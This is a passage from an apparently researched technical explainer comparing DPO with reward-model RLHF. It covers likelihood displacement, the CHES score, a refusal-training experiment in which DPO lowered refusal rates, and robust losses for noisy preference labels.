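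They also compared the two kinds of learning directly. They trained DPO and a reward model from the same GPT-2-large model on between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. Both fitted at least 85% of the training pairs. The reward model's lead over DPO's implicit reward in ranking new pairs grew as the number of training pairs fell, on labels for both overall quality and safety. This supports the general claim that reward models need less data, though it doesn't show that sparse features are the reason.

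### How can a reward model help if it adds no information?

Two-stage RLHF often beats DPO in practice, which is puzzling because both start from the same comparisons. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that a reward model can only lose information from the comparisons it learns from. The answers the policy generates during reinforcement learning add no new preference information either, because the reward model labels them rather than a person.

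Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO-style training find the same policy if optimisation is perfect, there is no reference model, and the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards. They prove that this also holds with a reference model if the network can represent the best policy. These conditions seem close to ordinary practice, since developers usually build the reward model and the policy from the same network.

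They then ran an experiment designed to meet the conditions as closely as possible. They trained language models from the Pythia family to summarise Reddit posts, using human comparisons of summaries. They trained one version with DPO directly on those comparisons. For the other, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons from the same starting checkpoint, generated 25 summaries of each post, and paired the highest-scoring summary with the lowest-scoring one. They then ran DPO on these new pairs with the same settings. GPT-4o judged the results.

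The version with the reward model won by about 10 to 12 percentage points, whether training used all the human comparisons or only a fraction. A round of training with the reward model also improved a policy that had already finished DPO, without any new human labels. Because the reward-model version also had fresh answers, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward model, but it does rule out differences in the loss, the optimiser or the original labels as explanations.

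### Judging may be easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues test several explanations for the gap. One is that extra samples make optimisation easier, but almost tripling the number of prompts barely changed the results. Another is that reward models are better at using varied data, in which case their advantage should disappear with a narrow dataset. To test this, the team had GPT-4o label summaries that all came from a single fine-tuned model. Relabelling that model's summaries with a reward model gave no advantage over DPO, but a further round on the DPO policy's own summaries still improved that policy.

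They also trained three kinds of reward model, all the same size and on the same data. The standard kind, which gives each complete summary a single score, predicted held-out comparisons best. A score built from token probabilities did worse, and DPO's implicit reward, which compares those probabilities with a reference model's, did worst. The order was the same when they used each model to pick the best of many summaries. This suggests that the standard reward model's advantage begins with how well it learns the original comparisons, but doesn't explain why it learns them better.

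They favour the explanation that judging an answer is often simpler than writing one. They compare it to a maze, where checking a route only requires seeing that it reaches the goal without crossing a wall, but finding one requires knowing which way to turn at every point. If neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, a reward model can learn to judge from a limited dataset. Reinforcement learning then only has to search the policies that are best for some simple reward, while DPO has to search all policies. The two methods would become equivalent with enough data, because the comparisons would then determine what to write in every situation.

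Swamy and colleagues tested whether summarisation has this property by varying the reward model's size. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose summaries nearly as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better. Judging summaries therefore seems to require less capacity than writing them.

Two further experiments removed the difference in difficulty between judging a summary and writing one, which should also remove the benefit of a reward model. In the first, the models wrote two-word summaries, which require almost no planning, and the extra round with a reward model raised the win rate by about 1 point at most. The second measured quality with ROUGE-L, which counts how many words of a summary appear in the same order in a reference summary written by a person. A judge needs the reference summary to apply this measure, and anyone who has it can copy it. The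 reward model brought no improvement in this experiment.

Both results match the prediction, but they have other possible explanations. Two-word outputs leave little room for any method to improve. ROUGE-L depends on a reference text that the reward model isn't given for new posts, so the reward model may just have been too inaccurate to help. A second pass of ordinary DPO raised the ROUGE-L score slightly, which is evidence against a simple ceiling in that test. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against their explanation than against the others.

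Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) dispute this kind of explanation in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They agree that implicit rewards generalise less well than ordinary reward models, especially on data unlike the training set, even when both use the same network, data and loss. But they present evidence against the claim that this happens because the model must be able to write good answers as well as judge them. They think small design choices in how a model computes its reward can greatly affect how well it generalises. If they are right, the usual reward model would still be better than DPO's implicit one, but not because judging is easier than writing.

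### Do these results apply to large models?

The constructed examples show that DPO can fail, but not how often it does. Shi and colleagues' proofs typically establish that one method wins on at least one task, and the tasks they build have three possible answers. A language model has billions of parameters and an enormous number of possible answers, and no one has measured how far the rewards it can express are from those that reflect people's actual preferences.

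One form of misspecification probably matters less in large models. A network with billions of parameters can fit almost any set of labels on 60,000 preference pairs, so it is unlikely to face the conflict in Gopalan and colleagues' example, where matching one recorded pair made it impossible to match another. In their experiments, accuracy generally rose as they trained more of the network, with smaller gains beyond 75% of it. The problem may return when developers train only a small adapter to save memory, as many do with large models. It can also affect answers outside the dataset, because updates that fit the recorded pairs change the probabilities of other answers.

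The argument about limited data depends less on the size of the network. Using a larger policy doesn't add human comparisons, and a perfect fit to the training pairs is weak evidence of how it will rank new answers. The gap of 10 to 12 points that Swamy and colleagues found didn't shrink as they added data, which suggests that summarisation datasets are still far too small for the two methods to become equivalent. Limited data seems the stronger reason to expect a separate reward model to help large models, although the evidence comes from small ones, including a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model.

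A good reward model also becomes harder to build as tasks get more difficult. Few people can reliably judge a long proof or a large program, and training a reward model on unreliable judgements may put RLHF in the case where DPO does better. A program that runs tests or checks a final answer avoids this problem because it doesn't learn from human judgements. Swamy and colleagues expect the gap to widen on tasks that need long-range planning, such as conversations with several turns or work by AI agents, but they did not test any such tasks.

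## Why can training make the preferred answer less likely?

DPO can lower the probability of the answers that labellers chose. When this happens, the loss falls and the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one grows, but both answers become less likely, and their lost probability goes to other answers. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. It can happen even when labellers agree and have only one aim in mind, and the network is large enough for the task.

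### The loss depends only on a ratio

Suppose a reference model writes the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt 10% of the time each. After some DPO training, the model writes the chosen answer 5% of the time and the rejected answer 0.5% of the time. With a beta of 0.1, the implicit reward of the chosen answer is $0.1 \log(0.05/0.1)$, or about −0.07, and that of the rejected answer is $0.1 \log(0.005/0.1)$, or about −0.30. The gap of 0.23 lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.585, even though the model now writes the chosen answer half as often. The 14.5 percentage points that the two answers lost have gone to answers outside the preference pair.

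The reference model's probabilities stay fixed, so the loss on this pair depends only on the ratio of the two current probabilities. The loss is the same whenever the chosen answer is ten times as likely as the rejected one.

| | Chosen | Rejected | All other answers | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0.693 |
| Chosen answer rises | 50% | 5% | 45% | 0.585 |
| Chosen answer stays the same | 10% | 1% | 89% | 0.585 |
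| Chosen answer falls | 5% | 0.5% | 94.5% | 0.585 |

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that DPO can minimise its loss by driving the rejected answer's probability towards zero, even if the chosen answer also becomes less likely. If labellers compared every possible pair of answers often enough to reveal the true preference rates, the comparisons would determine the ratios between the answers' probabilities, and therefore each probability, because the probabilities sum to 1. But most datasets have only two answers per prompt.

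A reward model's loss also depends only on the gap between two answers' scores. Unlike probabilities, though, these scores don't have to sum to one, so both can fall without any other score rising. In the second stage of RLHF, the policy samples answers that have gained probability, and the reward model scores them. A bad answer therefore soon loses the probability it gained, unless the reward model overrates it. DPO on a fixed dataset never samples these answers, so it doesn't correct their gains.

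A fall in the chosen answer's probability isn't always a mistake. If three answers have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the second would beat the first in a comparison, but the best policy may still write it less often to make room for the third. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call displacement benign when the answers that gain are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. (Razin also led the later work on why implicit rewards generalise poorly.)

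### Why similar answers fall together

DPO pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected one down equally hard, but the chosen answer can still fall because both pushes change the same parameters. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log probabilities, meaning the directions in which the parameters would have to move to raise each one fastest. A small DPO update moves the parameters along $g_w - g_l$, which changes the log probabilities in proportion to

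$$\underbrace{\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l}_{\text{chosen answer}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \underbrace{\|g_w - g_l\|^2}_{\text{its lead over the rejected answer}}$$

The second quantity is never negative, so the chosen answer's lead grows. The first is negative, making the chosen answer less likely, whenever $g_w \cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. This happens when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected answer's gradient is larger. For example, in a model with two parameters, suppose $g_w = (1, 0)$ and $g_l = (2, 1)$. The update direction $g_w - g_l$ is $(-1, -1)$, and an update with step size 0.1 lowers the chosen answer's log probability by 0.1 and the rejected answer's by 0.3.

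The chosen answer's log probability may rise slowly before it declines, as in a DPO run plotted in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), where the rejected answer's log probability fell throughout. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes how one training step on a pair also made answers similar in meaning to the chosen one more likely, and suggests that this spillover could contribute to displacement.

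### Preferring "No" to "Never" can produce "Yes"

To look for displacement in the simplest setting, Razin and colleagues gave three models statements to agree or disagree with in a single token. They fine-tuned the models briefly on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on one prompt with one pair of tokens. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

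| Model | Preference | Probability of chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% to 1% | Yes, variants of No |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% to 44% | Yeah, yes, variants of No |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% to 39% | Maybe, No, Never, variants of Sure |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% to 3% | Variants of Yes |

The fall in the last row is the largest but is harmless, because the probability went to the same word with different capitalization or a leading space. The tokens that gained probability in the other rows include some that mean the opposite of the chosen one. With a single prompt and one-token answers, neither conflicting examples nor a lack of capacity can explain these results.

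Razin and colleagues explain the drop in the preferred answer's probability through the vectors that a language model uses to choose its next token. The model turns the text so far into a vector called the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary also has a vector, and its score is the inner product of that vector with the hidden embedding. DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, so any component the two tokens' vectors share cancels out.

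For example, suppose the first coordinate separates positive words from negative ones and the second separates common replies from rare ones. "No" is $(-3, 1)$, "Never" is $(-3, -1)$ and "Yes" is $(3, 2)$. "No" and "Never" differ by $(0, 2)$, so they differ only in how common they are. Moving the hidden embedding by $(0, 1)$ raises the score of "No" by 1 and that of "Yes" by 2, and lowers that of "Never" by 1. If the probabilities start at 80% for "No", 15% for "Yes" and 5% for "Never", they end at about 66%, 34% and 0.6% respectively. "No" becomes much more likely relative to "Never", but its own probability falls because "Yes" becomes more than twice as likely as before.

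Measurements on the real models are consistent with this explanation. In Gemma-2B, the difference vector between "No" and "Never" had a component of length 3.14 at right angles to "No" and a component of length 0.16 along it.

In the example, only the hidden embedding can change, and the drop in the chosen token's probability depends on that change. Razin and colleagues prove that if the hidden embedding stays fixed and only the token vectors change, training on one such pair never lowers the chosen token's probability. They use this result to argue against Ren and Sutherland's earlier explanation that lowering a rejected answer's probability shifts probability to the answers that were already most likely.

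The harm can also be temporary. In one run, OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never" with IPO, a related single-loss method that aims for a fixed lead of the preferred answer over the rejected one. After 25 steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 50 percentage points on average, but by step 100 nearly all the probability was on a lower-case "no".

### A score for finding the harmful pairs

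For answers of more than one token, displacement also depends on how similar the hidden embeddings are at each position in the two answers. Razin and colleagues turn this into the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Add up the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of an answer, and call the totals $H_w$ for the chosen answer and $H_l$ for the rejected one. Then

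$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

This has the same form as the condition for the chosen answer to fall, with embeddings in place of gradients. A high score means that this model represents the answers similarly. The score is an approximation because the exact theory multiplies each pair of embeddings by a coefficient between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues found that most of these coefficients were positive and set them all to 1. Calculating the score requires no training and only one run of the model over the dataset.

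To test it, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by score, took sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained models on each set separately with DPO. The chosen answers' log probabilities fell more in higher-scoring sets and rose in the lowest-scoring ones. Two simpler measures did not predict displacement: edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one answer into the other) and a comparison of only the last hidden embeddings.

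Pairs with high CHES scores often had a longer rejected answer. Over 99% of the inner products between embeddings were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, so a longer rejected answer adds more positive terms to the first part of the score. Filtering by raw CHES would therefore also select by length. Razin and colleagues filtered data with a version that averages over length.

### Training a model to refuse can make it refuse less

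They then tested displacement on a safety task, trying to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, refuse more of them. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench safety benchmark, and a judge model marked each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as better, and a reward model broke ties. They trained the models with DPO on 85% of the prompts.

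After training, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Both rates fell similarly on the held-out prompts. The training data contained no examples rewarding helpfulness, so a trade-off between helpfulness and safety can't explain the change.

For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. Like "No" and "Never", two refusals differ in ways that have little to do with refusing, and training on those differences made the model more likely to comply. Razin and colleagues found the same harmful effect when they trained separately on pairs of compliant answers.

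As a remedy, Razin and colleagues trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-averaged CHES scores, which raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% of pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. Pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tended to score low, so in this experiment the judge's labels alone would have identified many of the useful pairs. The score should be more useful where no such labels exist, although they did not test whether filtering by it improves general instruction following.

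They also trained on SORRY-Bench's own answers, which come from a variety of models and have human labels. The chosen answers became more likely, and refusal rates did not drop. Both results suggest that developers can avoid the problem by choosing pairs that clearly differ in the quality they care about.

Razin and colleagues don't claim that harmful displacement is universal. DPO has improved many models at following general instructions, which suggests that displacement is often benign in that setting. Their theory doesn't predict in general which answers will become more likely. Research on the problem continues, however. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls it a critical issue for single-loss methods and connects it with weak or ambiguous preferences, and *ACPO* (2026) proposes a remedy for models that process images as well as text.

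### Long answers with a few decisive tokens

Suppose a chosen solution reads "12 × 15 = 180, so the total is 200" and the rejected one reads "12 × 15 = 170, so the total is 190". The tokens before the first difference have the same probability in both answers, so they cancel in the DPO loss and receive no training signal. DPO makes the shared words "so the total is" more likely after 180 and less likely after 170, but the hidden embeddings in the two places are probably very similar, so the two changes largely cancel. If the model is less sure what to write after the mistake, the decrease can outweigh the increase, because less probable tokens have larger gradients.

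Small drops in token probability compound over a long answer. If a correct solution has 200 tokens and each token's probability falls from 99% to 98%, the chance of generating the whole solution falls from 13% to 1.8%.

That would be harmless if the probability went to equally correct solutions. But Razin and colleagues argue that so few answers are correct in mathematics that almost any displacement is catastrophic. They interpret earlier reports that DPO lowers scores on mathematics benchmarks as examples of this. The argument is weaker for problems with many valid solutions that are worded differently.

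*Smaug* (Pal et al., 2024) showed in controlled settings that training on pairs of answers that differ by only a few edits can cause displacement, where the preferred answer becomes less likely. Edit distance did not predict displacement in UltraFeedback, but this doesn't contradict the earlier result, because two separately written chat answers seldom differ by only a few tokens.

### Adding a stronger pull towards the chosen answer

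Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty whenever the chosen answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. Writing $\hat r$ for the implicit reward, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO-Positive}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l) - \lambda \max(0, -\hat r(y_w))\big)\Big]$$

In the example where both answers start at 10%, any penalty weight $\lambda$ above 3.3 makes the loss higher than it was before training if the chosen answer falls to 5% and the rejected one to 0.5%. But keeping the chosen answer at 10% and lowering the rejected one to 1% still reduces the loss to 0.585 with no penalty, and the 9 percentage points taken from the rejected answer go to answers outside the pair.

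A simpler remedy adds the supervised loss on the chosen answer, $-\alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, to the DPO loss. With $\alpha$ above about 0.16, the same fall in probability no longer lowers the total loss. ORPO already contains a supervised term. If both answers are single tokens and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the fall raises the ORPO loss from 2.37 to 3.00.

All these remedies make the upward push on the chosen answer stronger than the downward push on the rejected one. The chosen answer's probability then falls only if $g_w \cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$ multiplied by the ratio of the upward push to the downward push.

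| Loss | Upward push divided by downward push |
|---|---|
| DPO | 1 |
| DPO-Positive, $\lambda = 5$, once the chosen answer has fallen | 6 |
| ORPO, $\lambda = 0.1$, one-token answers both at 10% | 19 |
| DPO with a supervised term, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.1$, at the start | 21 |

The large ratios mean that these losses mostly train the model to imitate the chosen answer, which has drawbacks. Cho and colleagues stress that the supervised term keeps its full weight while DPO's weight shrinks as the chosen answer's lead grows, so imitation increasingly dominates training. In their analysis, an $\alpha$ of 0.1 or less left DPO's behaviour essentially unchanged, 1 gave sensible results, and 10 moved the model far from the reference model.

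They compared the methods by training a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback. DPO lowered the probabilities of both chosen and rejected answers. DPO-Positive and DPO with a supervised term both raised the probabilities of chosen answers and lowered those of rejected ones, but the supervised term also moved the model much further from the reference model. Cho and colleagues criticise DPO-Positive because it barely raised the probabilities of some chosen answers in a toy problem, but it did well in this more realistic test.

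Their method, BDPO, limits how much DPO can gain from lowering the rejected answer's probability. In the loss, it replaces that probability with the average of the answer's current and reference probabilities. In the 10% example, this average can't fall below 5%, so lowering the preferred answer to 5% and the rejected answer to 0.5% slightly raises the loss. The table shows scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

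| Method | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| DPO with a supervised term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| ORPO | 25.8 | not tested | not tested |
| BDPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

The differences are small, and each score comes from one training run. IFEval has 541 items, so chance alone could easily shift a score by 2 points. Preventing displacement clearly changes the probabilities, but these results give little reason to expect much better answers on ordinary tasks.

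The safety evidence is stronger. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, adding a supervised term prevented the drop in refusal rates, though filtering the data raised them more. Razin and colleagues did not test ORPO, and Cho and colleagues did not track its probabilities. The main reason to think ORPO avoids displacement is therefore the form of its loss.

None of these fixes addresses every way DPO can go wrong. With the restricted policy in Gopalan and colleagues' three-answer example, DPO-Positive ranked the best answer last, as DPO did. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) instead changes the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Razin and colleagues and Cho and colleagues used models with at most 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how severe displacement is in much larger models.

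### Improving bad answers without spoiling good ones

The models in the refusal experiment already handled most of the prompts well. DPO still trained on those prompts as hard as on the rest, because it gives every pair the same starting weight regardless of how good the reference model's answer is. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) proves that a trade-off of this kind is unavoidable for a broad family of losses, including DPO and IPO.

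They suppose that the reference model is ideal on some prompts and poor on others. They define an ideal policy as one that writes answers in proportion to people's preferences, so if 70% of people prefer the first of two answers, it writes that answer 70% of the time. They show that if a loss in this family brings the policy closer to the ideal on prompts where the reference model is poor, it must move the policy away from the ideal on prompts where the reference model is already ideal.

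The formula for DPO's best policy shows why training can make the preferred answer less likely. Suppose people prefer the first answer by 70% to 30% on each of two prompts. The reference model produces that answer 70% of the time on one prompt and 30% on the other. The table shows how often the trained policies produce it.

| Prompt | Reference | DPO, $\beta = 1$ | DPO, $\beta = 0.5$ | TYPO, $\lambda = 1$ |
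|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already ideal | 70% | 84% | 93% | 70% |
| Poor | 30% | 50% | 70% | 50% |

DPO multiplies the reference model's odds by the same factor on both prompts. A factor large enough to correct the prompt where the reference model does poorly is too large for the prompt where it does well, and no choice of beta avoids this.

The last column is Hu and colleagues' alternative, TYPO. Its first term is lowest when the policy's own probabilities match people's choices, and its second imitates answers sampled from the reference model:

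$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TYPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right)\right] + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\big]$$

On the good prompt, both terms are lowest at 70%, so the policy stays there at any $\lambda$. On the poor prompt, it settles between 30% and 70%. TYPO is still a single-loss method without a reward model. Its first term also depends only on a ratio, so it wouldn't prevent displacement by itself. But the second term raises the loss if the policy stops writing answers that the reference model often writes.

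Whether DPO's behaviour here counts as damage depends on the goal. A developer who wants the model to give the most popular answer as often as possible would see 84% as an improvement on 70%. Two-stage RLHF has the same best policy as DPO in this example, so a separate reward model wouldn't remove the trade-off. Hu and colleagues' evidence comes mostly from problems with three possible answers, where only TYPO improved the answers to the poor prompt without changing those to the good one. They also trained one language model, Pythia-2.8B, on HH-RLHF.

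The example assumes that the dataset shows the true 70:30 split. When each prompt has just one labelled pair, as in many public datasets, the chosen answer wins 100% of the recorded comparisons. Hu and colleagues show that the minimum of DPO's loss then doesn't depend on the reference model, for any value of beta. In practice, developers keep the policy near the reference by stopping early and using other limits on training, but such limits break the exact equivalence between DPO and RLHF. In a three-answer test, the two methods found almost the same policy without weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters. The policies grew further apart as Hu and colleagues applied a similar penalty to the policy more strongly.

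## Why does the quality of the feedback matter so much?

DPO and ORPO treat every recorded choice as correct, so bad feedback directly affects the policy. Three faults are common. The dataset may mark one answer as chosen when the labeller preferred the other. The labeller may have had no preference but had to pick an answer. Or both answers may be unlike anything the model would write, in which case even a correct label may do little to improve its behaviour. A separate reward model trained on the same labels has much of the same problem.

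### Wrong labels shrink preferences

Suppose 90% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and 20% of the labels are the wrong way round. A then wins 80% of the comparisons made by people who prefer it and 20% of those made by people who don't:

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

The score gap that best fits the data falls from $\log(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.20$ to $\log(0.74/0.26) \approx 1.05$. A reward model learns the same reduced gap because it minimises the same loss.

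A still comes out ahead. As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, random errors never turn a majority into a minority, and they don't change the order of Borda counts. With a beta of 0.1 and a neutral reference model, the best policy writes A more than 99.99% of the time.

Wrong labels weaken strong preferences the most. If 20% of labels are wrong, no answer can win more than 80% of comparisons, so the score gap between two answers can't exceed 1.39. The gap shrinks from 4.60 to 1.35 for a preference that 99% of people share, but only from 0.41 to 0.24 for one that 60% share. This matters when developers add up scores for several aims, because a near-unanimous judgement about safety loses a larger share of its score gap than a mild preference about style.

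These figures assume many labels for each pair. With only one label each, 26% of such pairs list the less popular answer as chosen. Errors account for 18 of those percentage points, and people who hold the minority view account for the other 8. A network that learns general patterns can still follow the majority, but one that memorises every pair learns the wrong order for about a quarter of them.

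### Why DPO keeps widening the gap

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, explain why memorising labels is a particular danger for DPO. When every recorded label for a pair favours the same answer, the best-fitting score gap is infinite, so the best policy never writes the other answer, whatever the value of beta. This can happen even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer an answer, three labels will all favour it 51% of the time, and a pair with only one label never records any disagreement.

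They trace the problem to the log odds. Raising an answer's win rate from 98% to 99% adds about as much to its score as raising it from 50% to 67%. Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), uses the win rate itself as the reward. This leads to a loss with a fixed target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\Delta h_{\pi_\theta} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

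Here $\Delta h_{\pi_\theta}$ is the chosen answer's log ratio minus the rejected answer's. Suppose there are two answers, the reference model gives them equal probability, and every label favours the first. With a beta of 1, the target is 0.5 and the policy produces the first answer 62% of the time. With a beta of 0.1, the target is 5 and the policy produces it 99.3% of the time. DPO would reach 100% with either beta.

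IPO still trains on preference pairs with one loss and no reward model. It scores an answer by its average win rate, which is its Borda count, so it averages over disagreement between people rather than resolving it. It also can't detect mislabelled pairs, and each one trains the model towards a finite target in the wrong direction.

In theory, a reward model's scores would have the same infinite gap. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that in practice developers regularise reward models, which leaves them underfitted, so their scores stay finite and the KL penalty keeps working. If the gap is 2 and beta is 1, the best policy in the two-answer example writes the winner 88% of the time. DPO loses this accidental protection, although stopping training early can partly replace it. The paper's experiments use only three or four possible answers and no language models. In one of them, DPO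 always wrote the top answer at every beta the researchers tried, while IPO stayed near the reference model when beta was large.

### Correcting for a known error rate

If developers know how often labels are wrong, they can build the error rate $\varepsilon$ into the loss. Let $\ell$ be the DPO loss on a pair as labelled and $\ell'$ the loss with the label reversed. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, compare two ways of combining them:

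$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell + \varepsilon\,\ell', \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell - \varepsilon\,\ell'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, suggested in 2023, gives some weight to the opposite label in case the given label is wrong. Chowdhury and colleagues' robust DPO (rDPO) subtracts the opposite label's loss instead. If 20% of the labels are wrong, rDPO uses 1.33 times the loss for the given label minus 0.33 times the loss for the opposite label. Averaged over correct and incorrect labels, this equals the loss that correct labels would have given.

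The table applies both losses to the example in which 90% of people prefer A, 20% of labels are wrong and there are unlimited labels.

| Loss | Assumed error rate | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with correct labels | none | 2.20 |
| DPO | none | 1.05 |
| cDPO | 20% | 0.59 |
| rDPO | 10% | 1.39 |
| rDPO | 20% | 2.20 |
| rDPO | 25% | 3.89 |
| rDPO | 30% | no limit |

rDPO recovers the true gap exactly if it uses the right error rate. Overestimating the rate is more dangerous than underestimating it, because if the assumed rate is above 26%, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. We can't determine the rate from the labels alone, since a 74% win rate might come from a 90% preference with errors or from a 74% preference without them. Chowdhury and colleagues assume the rate is known, and in practice they tune it by cross-validation, trying several values and checking them on held-out pairs.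 They also assume errors are random and equally likely on every pair, but real labellers probably make more mistakes when two answers are close.

The two losses also behave differently when each pair has only one label. At an assumed label error rate of 20%, cDPO stops widening the margin at 1.39. But rDPO adds 0.33 to the weight that DPO gives each pair, so it keeps widening the margin after the model has fitted the label. It relies on correct labels for similar pairs to outweigh the wrong ones.

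Even a perfect correction can't restore the information lost to wrong labels. In Chowdhury and colleagues' analysis, the number of pairs needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of wrong labels. Training needs about 2.8 times as many pairs when 20% of labels are wrong as when none are, and about 25 times as many when 40% are wrong.

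### A reward model passes errors on

Chowdhury and colleagues tested both kinds of training on film reviews. GPT-2-large wrote pairs of continuations of real reviews, and a sentiment classifier, which served as the true reward, scored how positive each one was. They took 10,000 pairs with a clear difference in score, reversed 40% of the labels at random, and trained on the result. The table shows the average reward of the trained models' reviews. With correct labels, both DPO and PPO achieved 0.99.

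| Correction | Direct training | Reward model and PPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Conservative | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Robust | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The ordinary reward model didn't filter out the errors, and PPO's fall from 0.99 to 0.78 shows that wrong labels affected the policy. PPO ran for only one pass over the data, so its lower score than DPO's may not generalize. The robust correction also helped the reward model, so developers can use it in either kind of training. IPO scored 0.82, below uncorrected DPO, which fits the view that limiting the margin doesn't correct wrong labels. The conditions suited rDPO unusually well because the researchers had added the errors at random and at a known rate.

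### Errors and weak examples in a simulated robot

*Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (Alfano, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) tested preference losses on a four-legged robot in a physics simulator, where the true reward could be measured exactly. The robot could already walk and had to learn to walk without using one leg. The starting controller scored 1,700 on this new task, and one trained specifically for it scored 3,900. The preference data consisted of 1,280 pairs of walks.

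In the standard dataset, each pair had one walk from each controller. The researchers then reversed 10% or 30% of the labels. In a separate mixed-quality dataset, they chose the controller for each walk at random, so about a quarter of the pairs compared two walks from the unsuitable controller. Each score is an average over 25 training runs.

| Method | Standard data | 10% reversed | 30% reversed | Mixed quality |
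|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3,528 | 3,082 | 1,519 | 2,766 |
| IPO | 3,618 | 3,162 | 1,133 | 2,937 |
| ORPO | 3,087 | 2,841 | 1,953 | 2,500 |
| Supervised training on chosen walks | 3,287 | 2,733 | 2,049 | 2,344 |

With 30% of labels reversed, DPO left the robot walking worse than before training. ORPO and plain imitation both stayed above the starting score, and imitation scored highest of the four methods. Alfano and colleagues conclude that losses with a supervised term cope better with wrong labels than losses without one, but worse with data of mixed quality. A likely reason is that when a label is reversed, the supervised term only trains the robot to imitate a poor walk, while the preference term also pushes it away from a good one. But when both walks are poor, the supervised term still trains the robot to imitate the chosen one.

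The researchers also searched automatically for better losses, and the best one for the dataset with 30% of labels reversed scored 3,417. This loss relied on imitation when the policy found the rejected walk more likely than the chosen one, and it gave more weight to the comparison as the chosen walk became relatively more likely. DPO instead gives the most weight to pairs whose labels disagree with its implicit reward, and these are likely to include mislabelled pairs.

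The robot results may not carry over to language models. Several of the discovered losses did badly when Alfano and colleagues used them to train language models, perhaps because 1,280 pairs cover a walking task well but very little of what people might ask a chatbot. The table also has no reward-model baseline.

### Labels without a preference behind them

Labellers have to choose an answer even when they have no preference. If 20% of labels were random choices of this kind, an answer that 90% of people prefer would win only 82% of comparisons. The result would be the same if 10% of labels were wrong, because a random label is right half the time and so does half as much harm on average as a wrong one.

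Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many empty labels aren't so random. They draw on sixty years of survey research showing that people readily answer questions they have no opinion on, and that wording and context can shape their answers. To look for the same behaviour in AI feedback, they examined PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets in which people rated material on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, people judge how harmful a prompt is.

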